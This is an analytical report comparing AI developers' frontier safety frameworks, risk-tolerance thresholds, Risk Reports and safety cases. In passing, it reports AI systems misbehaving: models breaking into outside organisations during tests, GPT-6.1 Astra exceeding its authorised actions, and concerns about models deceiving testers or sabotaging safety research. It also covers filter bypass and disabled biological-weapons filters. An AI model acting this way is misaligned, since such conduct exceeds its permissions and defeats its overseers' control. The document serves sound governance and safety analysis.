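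The Berkeley recommendations explain this choice with the example of a novice who learns from a model how to make a weapon. The risk might be tolerable if the novice had almost no chance of obtaining the materials, but without reliable estimates of that chance, they favor caution. They also warn that relying only on probabilistic methods could lead people to neglect dangers that can't be given meaningful probabilities. They therefore support limits on risk as a goal more than they support using numerical limits now.

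### How developers' policies score

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), SaferAI researchers used the scheme to grade the twelve companies that had published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. They scored each company on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for exemplary treatment. One researcher did the initial scoring for governance and another for the other three areas, then two more checked the results for consistency.

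The researchers weighted the criteria within each area by how important they judged each one to be, and gave the four areas equal weight in the overall score. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The "peer ceiling" in the table is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best policy on each criterion.

| Area | Lowest | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
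|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

Risk tolerance belongs to the second area, and almost every company scored below 10% on it. The exceptions were Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%). Companies did better at describing unacceptable outcomes in words. Meta received 75% because it names the catastrophes it wants to prevent in each field, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI received 50% for a threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse. But no company combined severity with a probability, and none scored above 10% on that criterion. Almost no company described seeking outside guidance on how much risk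 to accept.

Companies were similarly vague about controls. None scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as ensuring that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass them succeed.

These results show how far the policies differ from SaferAI's scheme, but not whether the scheme is right. The researchers took their criteria directly from Campos and colleagues' paper, and Campos and Papadatos co-wrote both papers. A company that rejects numerical tolerances on principle will score badly however carefully it manages risk. The researchers acknowledge this and call their criteria an aspirational benchmark. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

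The dispute about numbers doesn't fully explain the low overall scores. Without risk analysis and evaluation, the average of the other three areas has a median of about 19%, almost the same as before. Companies lost many marks on matters that a supporter of capability thresholds could also care about. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The ranking also depends on the method. The study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The SaferAI researchers looked only at the published frameworks, whereas other assessments also consider things like safety research. Frameworks can also be graded on broader criteria. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) proposes seven, with grades from A to F, and is less specific about which practices would earn a good grade.

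The study also checks whether a policy contains a commitment, without judging its quality. A company could therefore improve its score on risk tolerance by publishing a numerical limit that was far too high. SaferAI's researchers would still see some benefit in this, because outsiders could criticise the number and notice if the company later raised it.

### The objection from false precision

The estimates a developer would compare with a precise limit, such as "less than 1% a year", may be little better than guesses. Advocates of quantified limits accept much of this. Caputo and colleagues allow tiers without numbers because, they write, estimates for some risks have "unacceptably large error bars".

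Their main reply is that a developer has a risk tolerance whether or not it states one. Campos and colleagues argue that every company sets one implicitly when it decides which safeguards are sufficient, and that outsiders usually can't tell what it is. Raman and colleagues similarly observe that capability thresholds contain hidden risk tolerances. Under its ASL-3 security standard, for example, Anthropic accepted some risk of theft by hostile states, but readers couldn't tell whether that meant a 1 in 10 chance or a 1 in 1,000 chance.

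A good argument for stating a limit on risk is that the limit is a decision about how much harm to accept, so it can be precise even if nobody can predict the harm accurately. Stating it also lets people disagree openly about that decision.

But the reply doesn't show that a developer can tell whether it is within the limit. Suppose one group of experts puts a model's residual risk at 0.1% a year and another puts it at 10%. If the limit is 1%, the developer could release the model by relying on the first group, and the number would make a convenient choice look rigorous. Safety buffers would prevent this by requiring the developer to use the higher estimate. The developer would then have to reduce the estimated risk at least tenfold before release, even if the first group was right and the model was already well within the limit.

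## The case for deriving capability thresholds from risk limits

A company can state a limit on risk without basing its launch decisions on unreliable risk estimates. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that companies use such a limit to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on those thresholds. The limit gives a company a reason for setting a threshold at a particular level, and capability tests show whether a model has crossed it.

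SaferAI also derives measurable thresholds from a limit on risk, but it expects those thresholds to keep the risk within the limit. Koessler and colleagues require less, since they let other considerations influence the capability thresholds.

### Direct and indirect use

A company uses a risk threshold *directly* when it estimates the risk from a particular model and compares it with the limit. It uses the threshold *indirectly* when it works out in advance which abilities would push the risk over the limit, and writes those abilities into its policy. To identify them, the company sets the limit, models how a given level of ability would lead to harm, and works backwards to the level at which the risk would reach the limit.

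In either case, the limit can inform a decision or determine it.

| | The limit informs | The limit determines |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Executives weigh the estimated risk alongside other evidence | The company may not release a model whose estimated risk exceeds the limit |
| Indirect use | The calculation is one reason for choosing a capability threshold | The capability threshold must be where the calculation puts it |

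For now, Koessler and colleagues mainly favour the bottom left cell, but they would give risk thresholds a more direct role if estimates became more reliable.

Experts seem to agree that a risk limit should inform decisions, but are less sure about deriving capability thresholds from it. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions averaged 1.22, but the statement that they should be used to set capability thresholds averaged only 0.56. The statement that exceeding a risk threshold should automatically rule out deployment averaged 0. These results give only modest support to the central step of the 2024 proposal, and the survey is not fully independent of that proposal because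 Schuett co-wrote both.

### Arguments for and against a limit

Koessler and colleagues' main argument for risk thresholds is that they are more principled than capability thresholds, because they limit the harm itself. A limit can also help a company divide its safety budget. Suppose its biological risk is a tenth of the limit and its cyber risk is three times the limit. The company can then see that cyber risk needs more spending, whereas two capability thresholds might show only that the model had crossed both. A limit also lets the company choose the cheapest effective safeguard, and it stays relevant if a new technique makes a smaller model equally dangerous. Finally, a limit set early, like a capability threshold set early, is harder to weaken under commercial pressure.

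The main argument against risk thresholds is that companies can't evaluate them reliably. The experts in the survey agreed that the lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a problem (1.23), and agreed more strongly that companies might play down risks to stay within a limit (1.44). They were also concerned that limits from other industries might not suit AI (0.82). Setting a limit also involves difficult value judgments.

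Indirect use avoids some of these problems but loses some of the benefits. The company can make its estimates months before a launch, which leaves time to consult outside specialists. However, the estimates may be less accurate because the model has not been built yet. And once the company relies on a capability threshold, an increase in the number of attackers will not affect its decisions until somebody repeats the calculation.

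### What a limit has to specify

As a hypothetical example, a risk limit might allow a model to add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a cyberattack that costs more than $1 billion. Before applying this limit, a company would have to make several choices that Koessler and colleagues discuss.

The company first has to decide which harms count. This limit covers only single large attacks, so a model could help with thousands of small frauds and none would count toward it. It also leaves out deaths. The survey found strong support for separate risk thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22).

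The period matters because small yearly risks accumulate. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance becomes roughly 1 in 1,000 over ten years. The territory matters too. If the company counted only attacks in its home country, where half of all attempts took place, its calculation would include half as many attempts, and the model could give attackers twice as much additional help before reaching the limit.

It is harder to settle whether a model caused an attack, because an attacker might use it only to translate a manual or might depend on it for every step. The word "added" in this limit means the company counts the increase in the chance of an attack, so it would largely ignore an attacker who would have succeeded without the model. Counting every attack in which someone used the model would give a higher figure.

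The company also has to decide how much weight to give a model's benefits and the cost of reducing its risk. For example, it might accept a higher limit for a model that helps defenders repair software, or reduce risks that are already below the limit when this is cheap. The experts in the survey agreed (0.90) that companies should reduce risks that are neither unacceptable nor broadly acceptable, unless the costs are grossly disproportionate to the benefits.

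Finally, the company needs a rule for handling uncertainty. It could compare the limit with its best estimate of the risk or with a more pessimistic one, and this choice can matter more than the limit.

### Deriving a threshold from the limit

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that criminals make 20 attempts a year at an attack of this size, and that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The baseline risk is then 2 in 10,000 a year, since probabilities this small can be added. The limit allows the model to add another 1 in 10,000, which is half the baseline. Without safeguards, the model may therefore multiply each attempt's chance of success by at most 1.5.

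The general formula, with L for the limit and the other symbols as in the formula for added risk, is:

**largest permitted uplift = 1 + L ÷ (N × p0 × (1 − s))**

Here uplift means the chance of success with the model, before safeguards, divided by the chance without the model. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Attempts a year (N) | Baseline chance per attempt (p0) | Share of the model's help that safeguards stop (s) | Largest permitted uplift |
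|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 100,000 | None | 1.5-fold |
| 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 6-fold |
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | None | 1.05-fold |
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 1.5-fold |
| 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 6-fold |

A company that trusted the first two rows could turn them into an if-then policy. Below 1.5-fold uplift, a model would need no special safeguards against this kind of attack. Above that, the safeguards it needed would depend on the uplift. They would have to stop 75% of the model's help at 3-fold uplift, for example, and 90% at 6-fold. If the company's safeguards couldn't stop more than 90%, it would have to hold back any model above 6-fold uplift.

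The third row shows the method's weakness: the threshold depends heavily on the assumed number of criminal attempts. If only that assumption changes, from 20 attempts a year to 200, the risk limit allows a model without safeguards to raise the chance of success by no more than 5%. In practice, almost any useful model would exceed that threshold.

The baseline is also hard to check. At 20 attempts a year and a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, criminals would succeed about once in 5,000 years, so records of past attacks can't confirm the figure. A company would have to rely on a risk model instead.

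The formula also holds the number of attempts constant. If the model's release raised attempts from 20 to 30 a year, that increase alone would use up the allowance.

For these reasons, the calculation can't justify a precise threshold unless the company has good evidence for its inputs. It is more useful for showing which conclusions hold across a wide range of assumptions. A model with 100-fold uplift and no safeguards would exceed the limit even with two attempts a year. For a model with 2-fold uplift, whether it exceeds the limit depends on the number of attackers, so better information about them could help more than another capability test. The company would need to repeat the calculation whenever its information about attackers or safeguards changed substantially.

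Even with accurate inputs, the company would need a test for whether a model had crossed the threshold. One candidate is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do with and without the model. Of the seven AI companies assessed by the Future of Life Institute, only Anthropic had reported such a trial, according to the non-profit's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use Claude without safeguards.

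Trials with groups of this size could easily miss the differences in the example. Suppose that 40% of people succeed at a task without the model. A trial would need nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold improvement at the usual 5% significance level, and about 9,500 to have the same chance of detecting a 1.05-fold improvement. Scoring each plan on a scale, as Anthropic's graders did, would reduce these numbers, but groups of this size would still be far too small to detect a 1.05-fold improvement. A model that makes people 1.5 times as successful in a trial also might not have the same effect on real attacks, which are much harder.

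### Whether a limit that only informs can constrain

Koessler and colleagues' proposal allows a company to keep a capability threshold even when its own risk estimates suggest the threshold is too lax. This is reasonable when the estimates are poor, but it means the risk limit may not constrain the company at all.

Suppose the company in the example sets its threshold at 3-fold uplift with no safeguards, although its calculation supports only 1.5-fold. A model just below the threshold could then add almost 4 in 10,000 to the yearly risk, nearly four times the limit. If the company publishes only the capability threshold, outsiders can't notice the discrepancy. If it also publishes the limit and its assumptions, critics can ask for an explanation. The company might reply that it now expects 5 attempts a year instead of 20, which would make 3-fold uplift consistent with the limit. Critics could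 then examine the evidence for the lower estimate.

A limit that only informs decisions can therefore constrain a company, but only if someone, such as its board, is in a position to make the company justify those decisions. The constraint would be stronger if the limit came from a regulator, which Koessler and colleagues consider the most legitimate body to set one.

A company could also make some consequences of exceeding the limit automatic while leaving the final decision open. It could commit to investigating further whenever the estimated risk is too high, which the surveyed experts strongly supported (1.49). It could also allow its estimates to tighten a capability threshold but never to loosen it, so that an optimistic guess about the number of attackers couldn't justify releasing a more dangerous model. But an overly pessimistic guess would then be hard to reverse, and could keep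 a useful model off the market.

### What developers have done

No developer is publicly known to have derived a capability threshold from a numerical risk limit. The derivation must start from a severity combined with a probability, which none of the twelve frameworks graded in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* contains.

Developers have also published little about how they chose their thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found that OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind attributed its critical capability levels to "ongoing analysis" without giving details in its framework. Google DeepMind describes tracing the paths by which a model could cause severe harm, which resembles the modelling step in Koessler and colleagues' method. But these paths show only which abilities matter.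 A company also needs a risk limit and some estimate of likelihood to calculate how much of an ability is too much.

The survey suggests that companies may be reluctant to take this further step. Private-sector respondents, about a fifth of the sample, were neutral on whether capability thresholds should rest on risk thresholds (−0.08), while the others tended to agree (0.70). Schuett and colleagues found much broader support for basing capability thresholds on threat models, or accounts of how harm might occur (1.05 across all respondents).

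The closest known case is from Anthropic's trial of its 2025 model Claude Opus 4, in which the company treated an uplift of at least 5-fold as a sign of significant risk. However, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeats a complaint by the research organisation Epoch AI that it is unclear where the uplift thresholds came from.

An uplift threshold implies a limit on risk, but readers can calculate it only if they know the baseline. If uplift in the trial carried over fully to real attacks and the number of attempts stayed the same, a model with 5-fold uplift and no safeguards would add four times the baseline risk. This would be 4 in a million a year if the baseline were 1 in a million, but 4 in 1,000 if the baseline were 1 in 1,000, so the same threshold would allow a thousand times as much added risk.

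Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards even though the model's measured uplift was below 5-fold. It called this a "precautionary and provisional action", and explained it partly by citing continued improvements in models' knowledge of such weapons (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

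## The case for judging each model's risk in a written argument

After Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also found it hard to tell whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold in its policy. This threshold, AI R&D-4, was for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote in its log of policy updates that ruling this out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". The company did not want to rely on that judgment alone, so it also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one built around reports of this kind.

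Supporters of this approach want a developer to set out everything it knows about a model's risk in one argument, publish it, and let others challenge it. A capability test can't show whether monitoring works or whether a model tends to disobey, and a numerical limit depends on estimates that few people trust. A written argument can cover all of these, including those nobody can measure.

### What changed in Anthropic's policy

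Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, and its fourth revision, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. The policy still has capability thresholds, but most of them no longer trigger a fixed package of safeguards. *Version 3.4* (2026) lists four: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems in a position to commit serious sabotage, and the automation of research. For each threshold, a table describes what Anthropic plans to do and what every frontier developer should do.

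Most entries in the second column call for "a strong argument". For example, a developer whose model crosses the threshold for known weapons, which keeps much of the wording of CBRN-3, should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic still uses the term ASL for its current protections, but it found lists of required controls "overly rigid" for future models.

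The pledge to pause has changed more. In 2025 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3, Anthropic commits to delaying a model only in certain situations that depend on what its competitors do. An April revision added that the company remains free to pause at any other time.

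Anthropic's main reason is that the overall danger depends on every developer, so a careful company that stopped alone might leave AI development to careless ones. It also says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a future model is dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter (2026), reports that the company found its earlier policy had mixed results. The policy had led to stronger safeguards and encouraged rivals to write their own frameworks. But it had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had moved slowly.

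Holden Karnofsky, who gave if-then commitments their name in 2024, argued for the change from inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks that making such specific commitments was a mistake and that public goals work better. The policy now includes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of such goals, which Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to develop an in-house method of bypassing its biological weapons filters that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

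### Contents and review of a Risk Report

Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers all the company's released models, and any internal ones that pose significantly more risk of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. For each type of danger, the company must describe how the harm could happen, its test results, its safeguards and how well they work. It must then judge the remaining risk, say whether the model has crossed any of the four thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also report where its safeguards differed from what it described last time.

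Anthropic's specialists write the report and collect criticism from colleagues. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide what to do about the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a say in choosing directors, receive the report afterwards. They have to approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those of other developers.

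The public version may leave out sensitive material, but at least 200 employees must receive the full text. Outside review is required if a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the cuts are so large that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their findings, including their opinion of the cuts.

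### How a report arrives at "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which Karnofsky co-wrote, was the first report of this type and was meant as a trial. It assessed the risk that a model would act on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic has since assessed the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and, in its August 2026 *Risk Report*, later models.

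| Date | Models | Risk from misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mainly Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The August verdict rests on eight claims. Anthropic argues that its models probably can't do much harm without being noticed, and that the bad behaviour it knows about is unlikely to cause much damage. It thinks it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, undiscovered misalignment that shows up everywhere, and "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if one did. The other claims cover misalignment that appears only in certain situations, deliberate tampering with a model's goals, and whether the company has thought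 of all the important dangers.

Four pieces of evidence support the claim that undiscovered misalignment is "very unlikely". Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to produce bad models, and a review of how the company trained the new models, each make it "somewhat unlikely". No single piece of evidence is enough to establish "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on how strong the four are together.

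An example with invented figures shows how much it matters whether the four supports are independent. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of undiscovered misalignment. Each of the two "unlikely" supports would lower this to 20% on its own, and each of the two "somewhat unlikely" ones would lower it to 30%. If the four are independent, together they lower it to about 1%. But if a model that fooled one kind of check would fool them all, the reader's estimate should stay at about 20%. Suppose also that every misaligned model would try to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards would fail 30% of the time. The risk would then be about 0.3% in the first case and 6% in the second.

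Someone could call either figure low. Anthropic's February update log promised reports that would "quantify risk", but its policy does not require a probability, and none of the eight claims includes one. The table is still useful for comparing one report with the next. Readers can see that Anthropic thinks the risk has grown, but not whether it has doubled or risen tenfold. Misalignment is also the best developed part of the report, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the arguments about weapons and automated research as less formal.

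### When a premise turns out to be false

Anthropic raised its verdict on misalignment risk because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The incidents included three break-ins by its models at outside organisations during tests. A capability threshold might not have captured this increase in risk, because the incidents reflected the models' behaviour and the company's test set-up as much as the models' skill.

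The same report disclosed a failure that the previous report had missed. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, explains that a setting meant only for employees had turned off both the filters and the logs. About 50,000 vetted contractors had 133 million conversations on these platforms. Anthropic later had one of its models search the conversations. The model flagged 1,197 suspicious transcripts, and Anthropic found no clearly malicious use.

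The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. In the formula for added risk, the company had overestimated *s*, the share of the model's help that safeguards stop. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company retrospectively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result, though not above "low". Anthropic also concluded that other problems it didn't know about had become more likely.

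This example counts for and against written arguments. A false assumption can go unnoticed in a long document, even after executives have approved it. But Anthropic had to explain where its safeguards had fallen short of its earlier description, which gave it a reason to disclose the failure and revise its verdict. If it had only reported whether a model passed a capability test, it would not have needed to do either.

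### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed the sections on automated research in both Risk Reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that the February report did not adequately support its verdict of "very low" risk, and criticised the rigour of the argument. Readers could not have found this weakness from the verdict alone. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

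That threshold has been difficult to define, and Anthropic reworded it in April 2026 and again in July. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if training normally becomes 9 times as effective in a year, it would have to become 81 times as effective.

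METR spent eleven weeks studying the question with access to internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Five days after METR published this estimate, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, one day after writing that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, probably had not. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this decision on expected future models and its overall rate of progress.

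Both statements can be true, but they leave open whether outside review is required yet. The policy requires it for a report that covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's announcement concerned the pace of its research, so the company could argue that the requirement does not yet apply.

Outside review also has limited value to readers who can't see the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence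 means the public has to trust METR on the points that matter most.

Anthropic used its own model, Mythos 5, as a second reviewer of the August report. According to the iXBT article, the model's review described the report as mostly candid, but criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record allowed and objected that the company had left out the most informative incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The criticisms are useful, but a favourable review from a model would be weak evidence that the same model is safe.

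### Safety cases and a stated limit

A safety case is a more disciplined kind of written argument about risk. The developer states one main claim, such as that a model is safe enough for a particular use, and breaks it into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. Risk Reports have much of this structure but no fixed definition of "safe enough".

When a developer's argument has to meet a risk limit, correcting one estimate can make it fail. In the example of SaferAI's scheme, the main claim would be that theft of the model has less than a 1% chance per year of leading to $500 million of damage. The supporting claims would be that thieves have at most a 10% chance of obtaining the model, based on simulated break-ins, and that thieves who obtained it would have at most a 5% chance of causing the damage, based on tests and expert estimates. Multiplying these gives at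 most 0.5%, which is within the limit. If a reviewer showed that the chance of theft was 30%, the result would be 1.5% and the case would fail. Without the limit, the developer could accept the correction and still call the risk low.

A written argument can therefore work with a risk threshold, which can set the standard the argument has to meet. Anthropic uses looser standards. For sabotage, it recommends that developers argue their systems will not cause "substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe. For its own decisions, it asks whether the benefits justify the risks, a question two careful people could answer differently from the same evidence. The company concedes that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it would prefer independent bodies to decide which arguments are adequate.

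The evidence will also have to change as models improve. According to Anthropic's policy, a developer can at first rely mostly on showing that a model cannot carry out serious sabotage. Later it will need to show that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model, or that the model has no propensity to deceive people. Evidence about propensity is harder to trust, because a capable model may notice when someone is testing it. Once models do much of the research behind a safety case, the developer also has to consider whether those models have manipulated the results.

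### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI moved towards safety cases in autumn 2026. Its proposal would require structured safety documentation before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, so the company would have to make its argument while still training the model. This timing makes sense for dangers that arise before release, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. Under the existing framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

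On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

This is good evidence that capability thresholds are not enough by themselves. OpenAI held the model back because of how it tended to behave, and a less capable model with the same tendencies could have passed every capability test. But the case also shows the problem with having no stated limit. By late November OpenAI had released a later version, Astra 6.2 (Mowshowitz, *AI #196*). To judge whether OpenAI should have released it, outsiders would need to know how both models behaved in the same tests and how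 much unauthorised behaviour OpenAI is willing to accept.

### Whether a written argument binds anyone

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic's policy no longer commits the company to anything important. The company decides what counts as a strong argument and can change the text whenever it likes, so the policy depends on trust. In the second part of his review, he calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also thinks that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's promises. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, similarly criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

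Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin by listing costly steps the company had taken anyway, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological questions very strictly, as Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He gave a stronger reply on 30 November 2026, when he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and would start training its next one in January, six weeks late. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the company will also wait 14 days before using newly trained models for research on their successors.

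These steps show that a company can hold back models without a rule requiring it to. But Mowshowitz's objection still applies, because Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can decide when to end it. Amodei said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January, but a different chief executive, or Amodei under pressure from shareholders, could be satisfied sooner.

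In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the August document, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of the reports at first, because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. So far, the reports have done more to inform outsiders than to constrain the company.

Amodei doesn't want to leave the constraint to companies either. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in the same November essay he called for rules to stop developers from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. These rules would resemble the if-then promise that Anthropic gave up in February, but they would apply to every developer.

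## How well capability thresholds track risk

The rules Amodei proposed, like OpenAI's existing framework, would hold a model back because of what it can do. The protection such rules give depends on how closely a model's abilities track the danger it poses.

### From helping a novice to thousands of deaths

The High level in biology and chemistry at OpenAI concerns meaningful help for novices, while the severe harm it is meant to prevent starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. To get from that help to that harm, a reader has to assume that:

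- some novices want to carry out a mass attack and would use the model to try;
- they can get hold of the materials, the equipment and somewhere to work;
- the model's help gets them past steps at which they would otherwise fail, including practical work in the laboratory;
- the weapon they make can kill thousands of people;
- DNA suppliers, the police and health services do not prevent or contain the attack;
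- the model's safeguards fail, or the attackers have a copy without any.

OpenAI's published framework contains no figures for these assumptions. In the table, two imaginary experts supply their own for a High model without safeguards.

| Assumption | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 5 | 20 |
| Share of attackers who obtain materials and a laboratory | 10% | 30% |
| Increase in their chance of making the weapon | 5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
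| Chance that the weapon kills thousands, despite society's defences | 5% | 20% |
| Additional mass attacks | 1 every 800 years | 1 every 8 years |

The two experts differ by at most a factor of four on any one assumption, but Expert B expects almost a hundred times as many mass attacks. Both could still agree that the model has reached the High capability threshold.

Developers know that such assumptions matter. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the number of potential attackers, and how long they would need access to a model, among the uncertainties the company will keep reviewing. The company withheld details of the attacks it had in mind to avoid encouraging them. That is a good reason to keep a method secret, but a weaker one for withholding a rough estimate of how many people might try. Ziosi and colleagues argue that safeguards are harder to justify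 and calibrate when developers don't tie them to concrete scenarios of harm.

### Different risks under the same label

OpenAI's High levels lead to harm in different ways. A High model in biology could help someone carry out a terror attack. A High model in cybersecurity could tip the balance between attackers and defenders by increasing the volume of existing kinds of attack. A High model in AI self-improvement would help OpenAI as much as giving every researcher there a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which need not harm anyone. OpenAI treats this level as a deadline for making progress on the protections that later models will need. The risks also vary within a single field. OpenAI considers biological weapons potentially more severe than chemical ones, but one High level covers both.

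These levels may therefore allow very different amounts of risk. Suppose a model just below High in biology adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of severe harm, while a model just below High in cybersecurity adds a 1 in 20 chance. OpenAI could release either without the safeguards it requires at High, even though the second is fifty times as risky. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the real levels differ this much.

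The severity of harm also varies between companies whose thresholds sound alike. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, a team of Amazon researchers and outside consultants, tested whether models could help with attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of casualties.

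### Claude Opus 4 in May 2025

Developers can also struggle to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The table shows the results of some of its biology tests. The planning trial figures come from *Claude 4*, an online summary of the safety report that Anthropic published with the model, and the rest come from the report.

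| Test | Result that would cause concern | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon | More than 2.8-fold uplift | 2.53-fold |
| Virology questions with images | At least 22.1%, the experts' average | Higher, but so was the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
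| Designing DNA that avoids suppliers' screening | A usable design that evades several screening methods | No design was both usable and undetected |

Only the virology score was above its mark, and Anthropic no longer found that test informative because the previous model had already passed it. But the planning result was close to its mark, and some outside testers reported that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tried. Anthropic was still studying whether ASL-3 was necessary when it released the model, and said it might remove the safeguards later. It noted that classifying a model takes longer as the model gets closer to a threshold.

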